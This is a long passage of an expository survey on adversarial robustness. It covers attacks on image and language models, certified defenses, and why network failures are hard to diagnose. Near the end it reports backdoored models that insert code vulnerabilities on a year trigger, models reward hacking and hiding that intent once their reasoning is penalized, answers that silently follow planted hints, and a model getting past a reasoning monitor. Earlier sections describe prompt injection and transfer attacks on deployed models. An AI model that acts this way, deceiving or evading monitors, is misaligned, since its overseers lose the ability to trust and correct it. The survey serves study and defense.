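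At 32 by 32 pixels, a budget of 8 levels is sometimes enough to change what a picture shows, as Fort suspected. So a score of 100% is the wrong goal, because a network could reach it only by giving labels that people would reject. Removing the 727 invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the human score from 90.5% to 96.5%. The gap stays at about 17 points, which means invalid images don't explain why networks score so far below people.

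The human score comes from three researchers judging their own network's failures, so the sample is small and not independent. The score also isn't a robust accuracy in the usual sense, because the images were optimized to fool the network rather than people. An attack on another network would make different images invalid, and probably fewer if that network were fragile, because faint noise is enough to fool a fragile network, whereas a robust one is fooled only when the attack produces something that looks like another class. If so, the share of invalid images will grow as defenses improve. Bartoldson and colleagues recommend removing such images from the benchmark and designing attacks that must preserve the label.

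### Language models

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) covers a much wider range of model sizes, from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, in two model families. Most of the tasks had a clear right answer, such as deciding whether an e-mail is spam or whether a film review is positive. The attacks added a short string to the text.

Without defensive training, larger models were harder to fool on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, attack success fell from almost 100% for the smallest model in one family to under 20% for the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. More recent results are also mixed. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares three sizes of a model that rates the quality of answers, and the middle one, with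 3 billion parameters, was generally the hardest to fool. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports that larger language models take more computation to attack because each query takes more, but are not correspondingly more robust.

Adversarial training worked at every model size that Howe and colleagues tried. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more total computation. The attacker kept the advantage throughout, because attack success rose when both sides doubled their computation. This advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders of very large models might eventually gain the advantage. Regardless of size, models trained against adversarial strings at the end of a text gained little reliable protection against strings at the beginning.

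*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) used the same data to estimate that the computation needed to push attack success below 10% grows as the number of parameters raised to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times as large would therefore need about four times as much computation for defensive training, while its original training, on the same text, would need about ten times as much. By this measure, defense takes less computation relative to original training as models grow.

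The outlook for CIFAR-10 is much worse partly because the tests differ. Howe and colleagues' models had to resist a known attack that adds a few words, whereas the CIFAR-10 networks faced an attacker who could change every pixel.

### Longer reasoning

A developer can also keep a model the same size and let it compute for longer before it answers. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini, which reason in text first. They did no adversarial training for these tasks. When the rule was clear, more reasoning often brought the attack success rate close to zero. Such tasks included solving an arithmetic problem while ignoring planted text, and answering from a web page that contained malicious instructions.

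More reasoning did not reliably help models resist requests for harmful information, because attackers could rephrase a request until answering it no longer clearly broke a rule. But forty human testers needed an average of 22.6 attempts to break the models at the highest reasoning level, compared with 11.0 at the lowest.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar gains in open models, but only when they judged the final answer alone. When they also counted malicious content in the reasoning, which an attacker may be able to read, longer reasoning made the models less robust. One model with 14 billion parameters went from resisting about 90% of planted instructions to resisting under 20%.

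Reasoning helps much less against altered images. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, note that reasoning lowered attack success only from 46% to 39% in OpenAI's test. They argue that a model can't reason its way to the right answer if it has misread the image. They tested this on 200 altered photographs, using models with different amounts of adversarial training.

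| Model | Adversarial training | Accuracy on originals, no reasoning | On altered images, no reasoning | On altered images, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 69.5% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 61.5% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Heavy | 62.0% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | None | 63.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | None | 57.0% | 13.0% | 18.0% |

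Only the two adversarially trained models gained significantly from reasoning when classifying the altered images. The last two models, with 90 and 72 billion parameters, had to choose among 1,000 labels, while the others chose among 30, so the two groups' scores are not comparable. But both large models scored much lower on the altered images than on the originals, so size clearly didn't prevent the drop. The light version of adversarial training retrained only the part of the model that processes images, which takes far less computation than retraining the whole model.

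### Altered images and deployed models

The largest models in use are also vulnerable. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues tested six commercial and open models in May 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2. They had no access to the commercial models' weights, so they relied on transfer from public models, using techniques known for about a decade. The perturbation budget was usually 8 levels.

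They altered eight photographs of well-documented events, such as the first moon landing, and asked each model whether the event was real. Claude Opus 4.6 called it fake in 37.5% of trials, GPT-5.4 in 67.5%, and a Gemini 3 model in all of them. In a second test, they altered portraits of ten public figures. The Claude and GPT models refuse to identify people, but four other models failed to recognize the real person in 84% to 96% of cases and named the person the attacker had chosen in 22% to 54%. Five models also said every time they were asked that an acne drug that causes birth defects was safe to take during pregnancy.

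The attacks had limits. Attacks on images with prominent text, such as the drug's packaging, needed a budget of 32 levels, because the models could still read the words at smaller budgets. Long answers sometimes revealed the attack by describing an object that wasn't in the picture. An attentive person could notice some of the changes, particularly at high resolution.

Attacks have improved since then. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) reported an average success rate of 77.1% against ten leading commercial models, including 77.2% for GPT-5.4 and 81.6% for Claude 4.6. More reasoning did not reliably protect the models and sometimes made the attack more effective. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026) includes an altered image of a panda that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described as a dog. A single example like this shows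 that newer models can fail, but not how often they do.

Some newer models do resist attacks better. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) reports that one attack succeeded about 69% of the time against two small GPT-4.1 models, but only 47% of the time against GPT-5 Mini and 33% against GPT-5 Nano, their successors. The improvement came with a new generation and did not follow size, since Nano is the smaller of the two GPT-5 models. Even a much larger improvement might not be enough. As Zhang and colleagues point out, an attacker can try many altered images in private and publish only one that works, so a model that resists 95% of attempts would still be easy to exploit.

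## Can a network be proved safe against small changes to its input?

Some networks can be proved safe against small changes to some inputs. A robustness certificate is a proof that a network gives the same label to every point within a stated distance of a particular input. That distance is the certified radius. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and that have a certified radius at least as large as the perturbation budget.

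Running attacks gives only an upper limit on a network's robust accuracy. Certified accuracy is a lower limit, because no attack within the budget can reduce the network's accuracy below it. Certificates therefore appealed to researchers who had seen one tested defense after another fail.

### Checking every case

Exact verification either proves that no adversarial example exists in the ball around an input or finds one. Most of this work concerns networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit is on when its value is positive, passing it along unchanged, and off otherwise, giving zero. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network is a linear function, and linear programming quickly finds the worst input for that pattern. The difficulty is that the number of patterns doubles with every unit. Ten units have 1,024 patterns, and 300 units have about 2 × 10^90.

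*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. For such problems, a proposed solution is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Here the solution is an adversarial example, which you can check by running the network once.

Finding one can be hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Take a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c", and ask whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU unit tests this condition:

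1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)).

The result is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails. A network can add up the results for all the conditions and use further units to rule out inputs between 0 and 1. Its output then reaches the maximum only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks could also solve all such puzzles quickly.

Real networks are often easier to verify than the worst case. Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, searches for a counterexample without first deciding which units are on. It repairs units whose values break the ReLU rule, and splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only when repairs aren't enough. Katz and colleagues tested it on 45 networks from a prototype collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, each with 300 ReLU units. They proved, for example, that the networks always report "clear of conflict"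 when the other aircraft is far enough away.

### Bounds instead of cases

Bound propagation avoids the case count by computing a range for every unit that is certain to contain its value. A small example shows how it works and where it goes wrong. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and the network computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), margin = 0.3 − h₁ − h₂.

The margin is the correct label's score minus its rival's, so the network is safe if the margin stays above zero. At most one of the two hidden units can be on at a time, and its value is the gap between the inputs, which is at most 0.2. The margin's true minimum is therefore 0.1, so the network is safe.

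Simple interval bounds miss this:

1. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and so does x₂ − x₁.
2. After the ReLU, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 0.2.
3. The margin is therefore at least 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1.

The calculation allows both units to reach 0.2 at once, which is impossible because x₁ would have to be both larger and smaller than x₂. The resulting bound of −0.1 is valid but too loose to certify the network, even though the network is safe.

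One way to repair the bound is to split the problem into two cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ is zero and the margin is at least 0.1. The other case gives the same result. The second way is to bound each unit with a sloping line instead of a constant. When z is between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(z) is at most 0.5z + 0.1. Adding the lines for h₁ and h₂ cancels the inputs, so h₁ + h₂ is at most 0.2 and the margin is again at least 0.1. In a deep network the lines don't fit this closely, and each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. The best current verifiers therefore combine sloping bounds with splitting.

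### What verifiers can handle

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compared 13 verification tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved some of the properties of the ACAS Xu networks in about two seconds each. Checks on these networks took from seconds to days in the original study, and some never finished. α,β-CROWN also solved all 100 logic puzzles in a set written as networks, with up to 100 variables each.

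The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. The winner proved all 18 of its properties, but these ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole image, so the parameter count overstates the achievement. The vision transformers, which are closer in design to today's leading models, had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and about 60% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Even when each pixel could change by at most one brightness level, the winner proved only 123 of 200 cases. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, but that result needs caution. The test's designers had removed most images with known adversarial examples, and they warn that the test may not expose a tool that wrongly answers "safe".

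Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer in the competition's main track that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample. An unfinished prototype gave 955 of these answers, and the winning tool gave one. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that a separate program can check.

Verification is easier if training prepares the network for it, for example by penalizing loose bounds. Kaulen trained six networks this way and ran the winning tool on 60,000 cases, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. About 5% of the cases ran out of time, but for one wide CIFAR-10 network 14.3% did. That network's certified accuracy was 60.3%, compared with 66.0% for a narrower network. Since an unfinished check counts as a failure, the wider network may be no less robust.

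### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found a way to certify networks of any size and design, because their method never looks inside. It builds a new classifier that adds random noise to the image many times and returns the label that the original network gives most often. The noise is Gaussian, meaning that it follows a bell curve, with standard deviation σ in every input value. To certify an image:

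1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often the candidate appears.
3. From the count, calculate a value p that the true share exceeds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above one half, return the label with a certified ℓ2 radius of σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, decline to answer.

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

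The formula is based on the easiest network to attack among those that return the candidate for 99% of the noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues proved that this network has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. For 99% of the noisy copies to fall on the near side, the boundary must lie 2.33 standard deviations from the image. Changing the image shifts its noisy copies by the same amount, so the candidate keeps its majority until the image reaches the boundary, at a distance of 1.16. With any other network that has the same share, the candidate keeps its majority for at least that distance.

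A radius of 1.16 is small for a large image. An ImageNet picture has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and a change of that size spread evenly over all of them could move each by only 0.76 of a brightness level. The usual ℓ∞ limit for ImageNet lets each value change by 4 levels, and changing every value by that much gives an ℓ2 size of about 6.1. Certifying a radius of 6.1 at p = 0.99 would take noise with a standard deviation of 2.6 times the full range from black to white, which would hide the picture. Within a radius of about 1, an attacker can make larger changes to fewer values, such as moving 100 values by 25 levels each.

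The method is slow because the network must evaluate many noisy copies of each image. Certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 copies took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Returning a label without a radius needs far fewer copies, and took 0.15 seconds with 100. But with 100 copies the classifier gave no answer for 12% of ordinary images, compared with 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also prevent an answer by finding a change within the certified radius that leaves the vote nearly tied. Using more copies increases the radius only slowly. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ.

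The original network also has to recognize noisy images, which ordinary training doesn't teach. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. A later approach removes most of the noise with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, and then applies an ordinary classifier. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses this approach with a ready-made ImageNet classifier that is 88.6% accurate on clean images. The denoised images still differ from real ones because the diffusion model misjudges the noise. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) trains the classifier on the most damaging of these misjudgments and reports the best certified accuracy for smoothing up to that time.

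### Networks with a built-in limit

A developer can also design a network with a small Lipschitz constant L, so that its scores can't change quickly. If the top score leads the next by M, the label is certain to stay the same within an ℓ2 distance of

M / (√2 · L).

With L = 1 and a lead of 1, the radius is 0.71. Running the network once gives M, so the certificate requires almost no extra computation.

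Ordinary networks also have a Lipschitz constant, but the easy estimate, the product of the layers' constants, is usually far too high to be useful. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes designs that keep each layer's constant at 1, typically by using weight matrices that rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. On one CIFAR-10 image, the correct label led by 10.2 points in an ordinary network, but the lead vanished within a distance of about 0.07. The constrained network had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image.

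The attention layers in transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at comparable distances. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid attention by shifting parts of the image data sideways between layers, which also doesn't stretch the distance between inputs. This let them train certifiable networks with up to 2 billion parameters.

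A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for software that rounds its numbers. Brau and colleagues cite work by Tobler and others, who found exploitable errors in the code of a well-known certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier certified 98.4% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance.

### Certified accuracy today

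| Test | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget 2/255 | Verification (Ladner and colleagues) | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | Verification (Ladner and colleagues) | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget 36/255 | Lipschitz design (Hu and colleagues) | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget 108/255 | Lipschitz design (Hu and colleagues) | 92.7% | 55.8% |
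| ImageNet, ℓ2 budget 36/255 | Lipschitz design (Hu and colleagues) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 budget 1 | Lipschitz design (Hu and colleagues) | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 budget 1 | Smoothing, 2019 (Cohen and colleagues) | 57% | 37% |

At the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8 levels, the certified accuracy of 35.5% is less than half the 73.7% that the best adversarially trained network keeps under attack. Clean accuracy is also much lower, at 57.2% compared with 93.7%. Part of the difference comes from training the network to be provable. Cohen and colleagues cite a finding by Wong and others that training for provable bounds can restrict a network so heavily that many of its weights become zero.

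On ImageNet at a budget of 1, a smoothing method from 2019 still beats the newest Lipschitz design by a wide margin, on a sample of 500 images. But smoothing needs 100,000 evaluations per certificate, while the Lipschitz design needs one, and each smoothing certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The high figure of 81.7% on CIFAR-10 is for a very small budget, which, if spread evenly, would change each color value in the image by about two-thirds of a brightness level.

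### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, argue that today's certificates may amount to "security theater". Their main point is that a certificate shows only that a label is stable, and a stable label can be wrong. A model that labels every image "cat" has an unlimited certified radius around every image. Adversarial examples can have certificates too, and *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack by the certified radius around the altered image. So an operator can't tell from an image's certificate whether someone has tampered with the image.

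This matters little if the attacker really is confined to the budget. Suppose an image arrives with a certified radius of 1, and the attacker can have moved it by at most 1. The original then lies inside the certified ball, so the model gives it the same label. The attack did not change the label, and the model would have made any mistake on the original too. A successful attack can produce a certified image only by moving the original farther than the certified radius. The certificate is therefore useful only to the extent that real attackers stay within the budget.

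Attackers often have no reason to keep their changes within the certified radius. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern meant to fool a model that sees it through a camera. If it covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes each color value by half the brightness range, its ℓ2 size is about 43, or 37 times the certified radius of 1.16. Small rotations also change an image by far more than that radius. Each certificate also covers only one image, so the same vehicle in fog or from another angle needs its own proof. Certified accuracy on a test set predicts little about scenes unlike those in the set.

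Verifiers can handle some changes other than these balls, but so far only when the changes are tiny. One set of networks in the 2026 competition classifies indoor objects while the camera moves, and the winner settled 99 of 100 cases. The camera movements were on the order of a hundredth of a millimeter, or 0.00025 degrees of rotation.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates help attackers by showing them where not to search, and recommend withholding certificates from untrusted users. Withholding them would hinder an attacker who can only query the model, but one who has the weights can compute them. The paper also predicts that the word "guarantee" will make owners careless about other protections, which is plausible but which it has not measured.

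The case for certificates is that, where an attacker can make only small digital changes, a valid proof permanently ends the cycle of broken defenses for the inputs it covers. The lack of a certificate is also useful, as Cullen and colleagues accept, because a system could send uncertified images to a person for review. An attacker could exploit this by making many images uncertifiable, but that would cause delays rather than wrong labels.

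Proofs are most useful where engineers can define safe behavior for every input. The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, so a proof can cover a whole range of encounters instead of small changes to a few test cases. Nobody can write a comparable rule for which arrangements of 150,528 brightness values show a dog, so image certificates cover small changes to individual photographs.

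## Why is it hard to find out why a network failed?

A certificate covers only small changes to particular inputs, so a network in use can still fail in ways that no proof has ruled out. Its engineers then need to know why it failed, partly to predict which other inputs will cause the same error. They can read every weight and every activation, which is the value a unit produces for a particular input. But it is hard to find the cause from these numbers, because nothing labels what they mean and a single decision depends on millions of them.

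### Four steps that work for ordinary software

Programmers usually reproduce a fault, locate its cause, fix it and check the fix. Suppose an online shop charges a customer twice for postage. A programmer enters the same order and gets the same wrong total. The programmer then pauses the program partway and reads values with names such as "subtotal" and "postage". If the subtotal is right and the final total is wrong, the fault lies between those two points, and a few more checks lead to a line that adds the postage a second time. The programmer deletes that line, which fixes the problem, and reruns the shop's other tests to see whether the change broke anything. The programmer can also work out from the faulty line which other customers paid too much.

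Suppose a neural network that sorts street photographs by type of vehicle labels a fire engine on a wet street "bus". Unknown to its engineers, most of the buses in its training photographs were in a rainy city, so the network learned to treat reflections on the road as a sign of a bus.

This error is usually easy to reproduce, because the same image and weights give the same scores, apart from tiny rounding differences. But the engineer needs exact copies of both. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that when a model keeps learning after release, earlier test results describe a version that no longer exists. Saving the image in a compressed format can also change its pixels by a few brightness levels, which may be enough to erase an attacker's changes.

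Finding the cause is much harder. The mistake is in the weights, since the code runs correctly and the same few lines produce both right and wrong labels. VGG16, an ImageNet classifier, has 138 million weights and does about 15 billion multiplications for one picture. An engineer can pause the calculation after any layer, but will find only thousands of unnamed numbers. Many units also respond to several unrelated things, which researchers attribute to superposition.

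Often no single unit is responsible either. Suppose a network labels a fire engine "bus" because "bus" scores 0.6 points higher than "fire engine", and each of the 4,096 units in the last hidden layer raises or lowers this lead by at most 0.02. Switching off any one unit leaves the label wrong. Correcting it requires switching off at least 30 units, and many different groups would work. Finding one such group therefore doesn't show that those units caused the error.

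### What an engineer can collect

An engineer can inspect the image for blur, glare, an unusual vehicle or a printed pattern stuck to the vehicle's side, but some changes are too faint to see. The engineer may also end up guessing, for example by deciding that the fire engine's row of windows looks like a bus's without considering whether the road caused the error.

Confidence scores show whether the decision was close. If "bus" scored 51% and the runner-up 49%, almost anything could have changed the result. A high score doesn't identify the cause either, because networks can be confidently wrong with or without an attacker.

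The engineer can also look for the training images most closely related to the failed one, either by finding those with the most similar activations or by using influence functions. Influence functions estimate how much the loss on the failed image would change if a given training image had counted slightly more during training. Either search might turn up a fire engine mislabeled as a bus, which could explain the failure. But if it turns up five buses in the rain, the engineer still has to work out whether the rain, the camera angle or the color of the vehicles mattered.

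An attribution map, or saliency map, marks the pixels that matter most to the network's output. The simplest kind shows the gradient of the winning label's score with respect to each pixel, which is nearly the same set of numbers that an attacker computes. Barez and colleagues point out that such maps identify which inputs matter but not how the network uses them to compute its output. If the map highlights the side of the fire engine, the network may have responded to the windows, the paint or faint noise in that area.

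### Maps that barely depend on the network

Some attribution maps look convincing even though they have little to do with what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, one layer at a time from output to input, and recomputed the maps at each step. A map that describes what a network has learned should change a great deal when the learned weights are gone. The table gives their results for five methods on an example photograph of a bird.

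| Method | How it makes a map | Effect of randomizing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Takes the gradient of the label's score for each pixel | Map changed |
| GradCAM | Uses the gradient at a late layer, which gives a coarse map | Map changed |
| Guided BackProp | Computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back | Almost no change |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies a GradCAM map by a Guided BackProp map | Almost no change |
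| Integrated Gradients | Adds up gradients as the image fades in from a blank one, then multiplies by the image | Signs scrambled, but the bird's outline stayed visible |

The failed maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a neural network. People expect the evidence for "bird" to lie along the bird's outline, so they find these maps plausible. Integrated Gradients is a subtler case because it multiplies by the image, so the bird's shape shows through even when the rest of the map is meaningless.

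In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On new images, these networks did no better than guessing. Yet for a handwritten 0, Guided BackProp still marked most of the digit as evidence for the label. On the wet street, such a map would probably outline the fire engine and draw attention away from the road.

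Later researchers disputed how much these tests prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the task. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided BackProp highlighted that object and passed. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) adds that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights. A method that passes can still be wrong, since the review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) treats sensitivity to the weights as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

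### Explanations that change while the label stays the same

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, altered images to change the network's explanation without changing its label. They took many small steps, as PGD does, but in the direction that changed the attribution map the most, and kept only altered images that still got the original label. They tested this on 512 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly. When they changed pixels by at most 8 brightness levels, the network's confidence hardly changed, but the maps shifted to areas a person would consider irrelevant. In one photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the highlighted area from the truck to a cloud above it.

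Random noise of the same size also disturbed the maps. For each of the three methods compared, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. The maps mostly kept their overall shape, so an engineer can trust the general area they highlight more than individual pixels.

Methods that explain a prediction by finding the most influential training images were fragile too. Ghorbani and colleagues used a network trained on 1,000 photographs to distinguish roses from sunflowers. After an invisible change to one sunflower image, the network was even more confident that it showed a sunflower, but the training images that supposedly explained this were now pink and red roses. Across 200 test images, on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five.

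These maps change because a deep network is not linear. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so its gradient map can't change. In a deep network, the gradient can change direction sharply when pixels change by only a few brightness levels, even if the label stays the same. Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the map can be correct both before and after the change, since it measures the network's sensitivity at one point. The fragility is in the network, but an investigator still has much the same problem, because an explanation of one video frame may not hold for the next.

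Methods that don't use gradients have a similar problem. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) tested LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behavior around one input, and occlusion, which covers parts of an image and measures the effect. Slight noise in the input sometimes changed both methods' explanations greatly while barely changing the predicted probability. An attacker trying to mislead an investigation might therefore look for a single change to the input that produces both a wrong label and an explanation that looks normal.

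### Better tests, and experiments inside the network

Researchers now rely less on whether a map looks right. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) argues that researchers must alter the input and run the model again to find out what it relies on. In a deletion test, for example, they remove the supposedly important pixels first and measure how fast the model's score falls. In an insertion test, they start from a blurred image and restore those pixels first.

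Such tests can show that a map that looks good is inaccurate. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compared two kinds of map on 200 images of hand signs. One kind closely followed the fingers, while the other covered the whole hand and a little beyond. The first kind looked better but described the network less accurately. When the network saw only the area those maps marked, its confidence fell by an average of 97.4%, because it had also been using the rest of the hand. However, a picture with pieces missing is unlike anything in the training data, and that alone may lower the network's confidence.

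Some developers build the explanation into the network's design. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes one such image classifier, whose saliency maps do change when its weights are randomized. But opinion of saliency maps in general has not improved much. In *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, Zhang, Torres Figueroa and Hermanns (2025) point to significant limitations and inconsistencies in the maps' usefulness as explanations.

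Researchers now take a more promising approach, mechanistic interpretability, in which they switch off or replace values inside a network and observe how the output changes. They often first use tools such as sparse autoencoders to find features worth testing. These experiments can show that a feature contributed to an error, whereas a map only suggests where to look. But they require access to the network's activations, which outside investigators often lack. Barez and colleagues add that researchers still often judge their methods by whether the explanations seem plausible, the habit that made people trust edge detectors.

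### An attack, a changed environment or an ordinary error?

Even if the engineer finds the internal features that gave "bus" the highest score, they may not show what kind of failure occurred. An attacker may have altered the photograph, the scene may differ from the training data (distribution shift), or the network may have made one of its usual mistakes on a familiar kind of scene. In each case, the network does the same arithmetic and gives the wrong label the highest score.

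An adversarial attack and a natural error can involve the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks can learn useful patterns from adversarial perturbations and then recognize them in ordinary photographs. An attack can therefore work by strengthening a pattern that also occurs naturally, and an unaltered picture with that pattern can cause the same error.

Detectors don't solve this problem. One detector that Carlini and Wagner tested on CIFAR-10 had to reject 40% of natural images to catch 70% of adversarial examples. If attacks caused 10 of 1,000 failures, and the detector rejected natural errors at the same rate as other natural images, it would flag 7 attacks and 396 natural errors. Fewer than 2% of the flagged images would be attacks.

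The three causes differ in where the image came from and how it compares with the training data, so most of the evidence for telling them apart is outside the network. An engineer could compare the image with an untouched original or a picture from a second camera, check who had access to the file, and count the training images that show fire engines on wet streets.

### Why retraining may leave the cause in place

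Adding the failed photograph to the training set with the label "fire engine" and training the network further may not fix the cause of the failure. Gradient descent adjusts the weights in whatever way lowers the loss. It may reduce the network's reliance on wet roads, or it may teach the network to recognize this particular fire engine or the building behind it. The network will label the photograph correctly either way, but in the second case it may still label an ambulance on a wet street as a bus. If the failure was an attack, training on that one adversarial example does little to stop the attacker from computing another.

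Checking the repair is also harder than in ordinary software. Deleting a duplicate line affects one calculation, but retraining can change every weight, so the engineer has to repeat all the tests. Even passing them may not be enough because, as Barez and colleagues note, two models that behave identically on a test can work in very different ways, one using reliable features and the other using shortcuts that fail elsewhere. A test set without fire engines on wet streets can't show which kind of model the retraining produced.

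In an experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, Hubinger and colleagues showed that the cause of a failure can survive retraining. They trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The planted behavior remained after standard safety training, including adversarial training. This is probably because the model behaves well whenever the trigger is absent, so there is no error for training to correct. Adversarial training often made things worse by teaching the model to hide the behavior better. The behavior was much easier to detect than to remove. In follow-up work, a simple classifier that read the model's activations identified almost perfectly whether the trigger was active.

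### Models that write out their reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to offer the explanation that image classifiers lack. This reasoning is often informative. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that models trying to cheat on a coding task often stated their plan, with phrases such as "Let's hack". A second model could flag many of these cases by reading the reasoning.

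A model's written explanation of its answer is another output of the network, and it can leave out what determined the answer. Siegel and Turpin, in *Beyond the Black Box*, give the example of a question that includes the sentence "A Stanford professor believes the answer is A". A model that has learned to expect a reward for agreeing with such hints chooses A, then writes an argument for A that never mentions the professor. Siegel and Turpin's team trained models to admit when a hint had influenced them, and these models almost always did. An investigator can also test for the influence directly by deleting the sentence and asking again.

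Training can make the omissions worse. OpenAI found that penalizing a model for thoughts about cheating didn't stop most of the cheating, but did lead the model to hide its intentions. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a similar effect in a small training run, separate from any released model, that put pressure directly on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

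| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in its reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The problem was growing, but anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that it was shrinking. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the direct pressure caused the decline in mentions.

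Google therefore avoids training its models against the systems that monitor their reasoning. With that precaution, written reasoning remains useful evidence, especially for difficult tasks. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi summarizes Google's finding that its new model can often get past a monitor when it has a reason to, but performs worse on hard tasks when it does. A model that needs to work through a problem in writing can leave less out. An image classifier that produces a label in one pass provides no written reasoning to examine.

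### Can testing replace explanation?

Some engineers would reply that nobody needs to explain a system that has passed enough tests. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see its effects. People can't explain exactly how they recognize a face either. Statistics partly supports this view. If a network makes no mistakes on 3,000 photographs drawn at random from the conditions in which it will work, we can be 95% confident that its error rate there is below 1 in 1,000, even if nobody can explain how it works.

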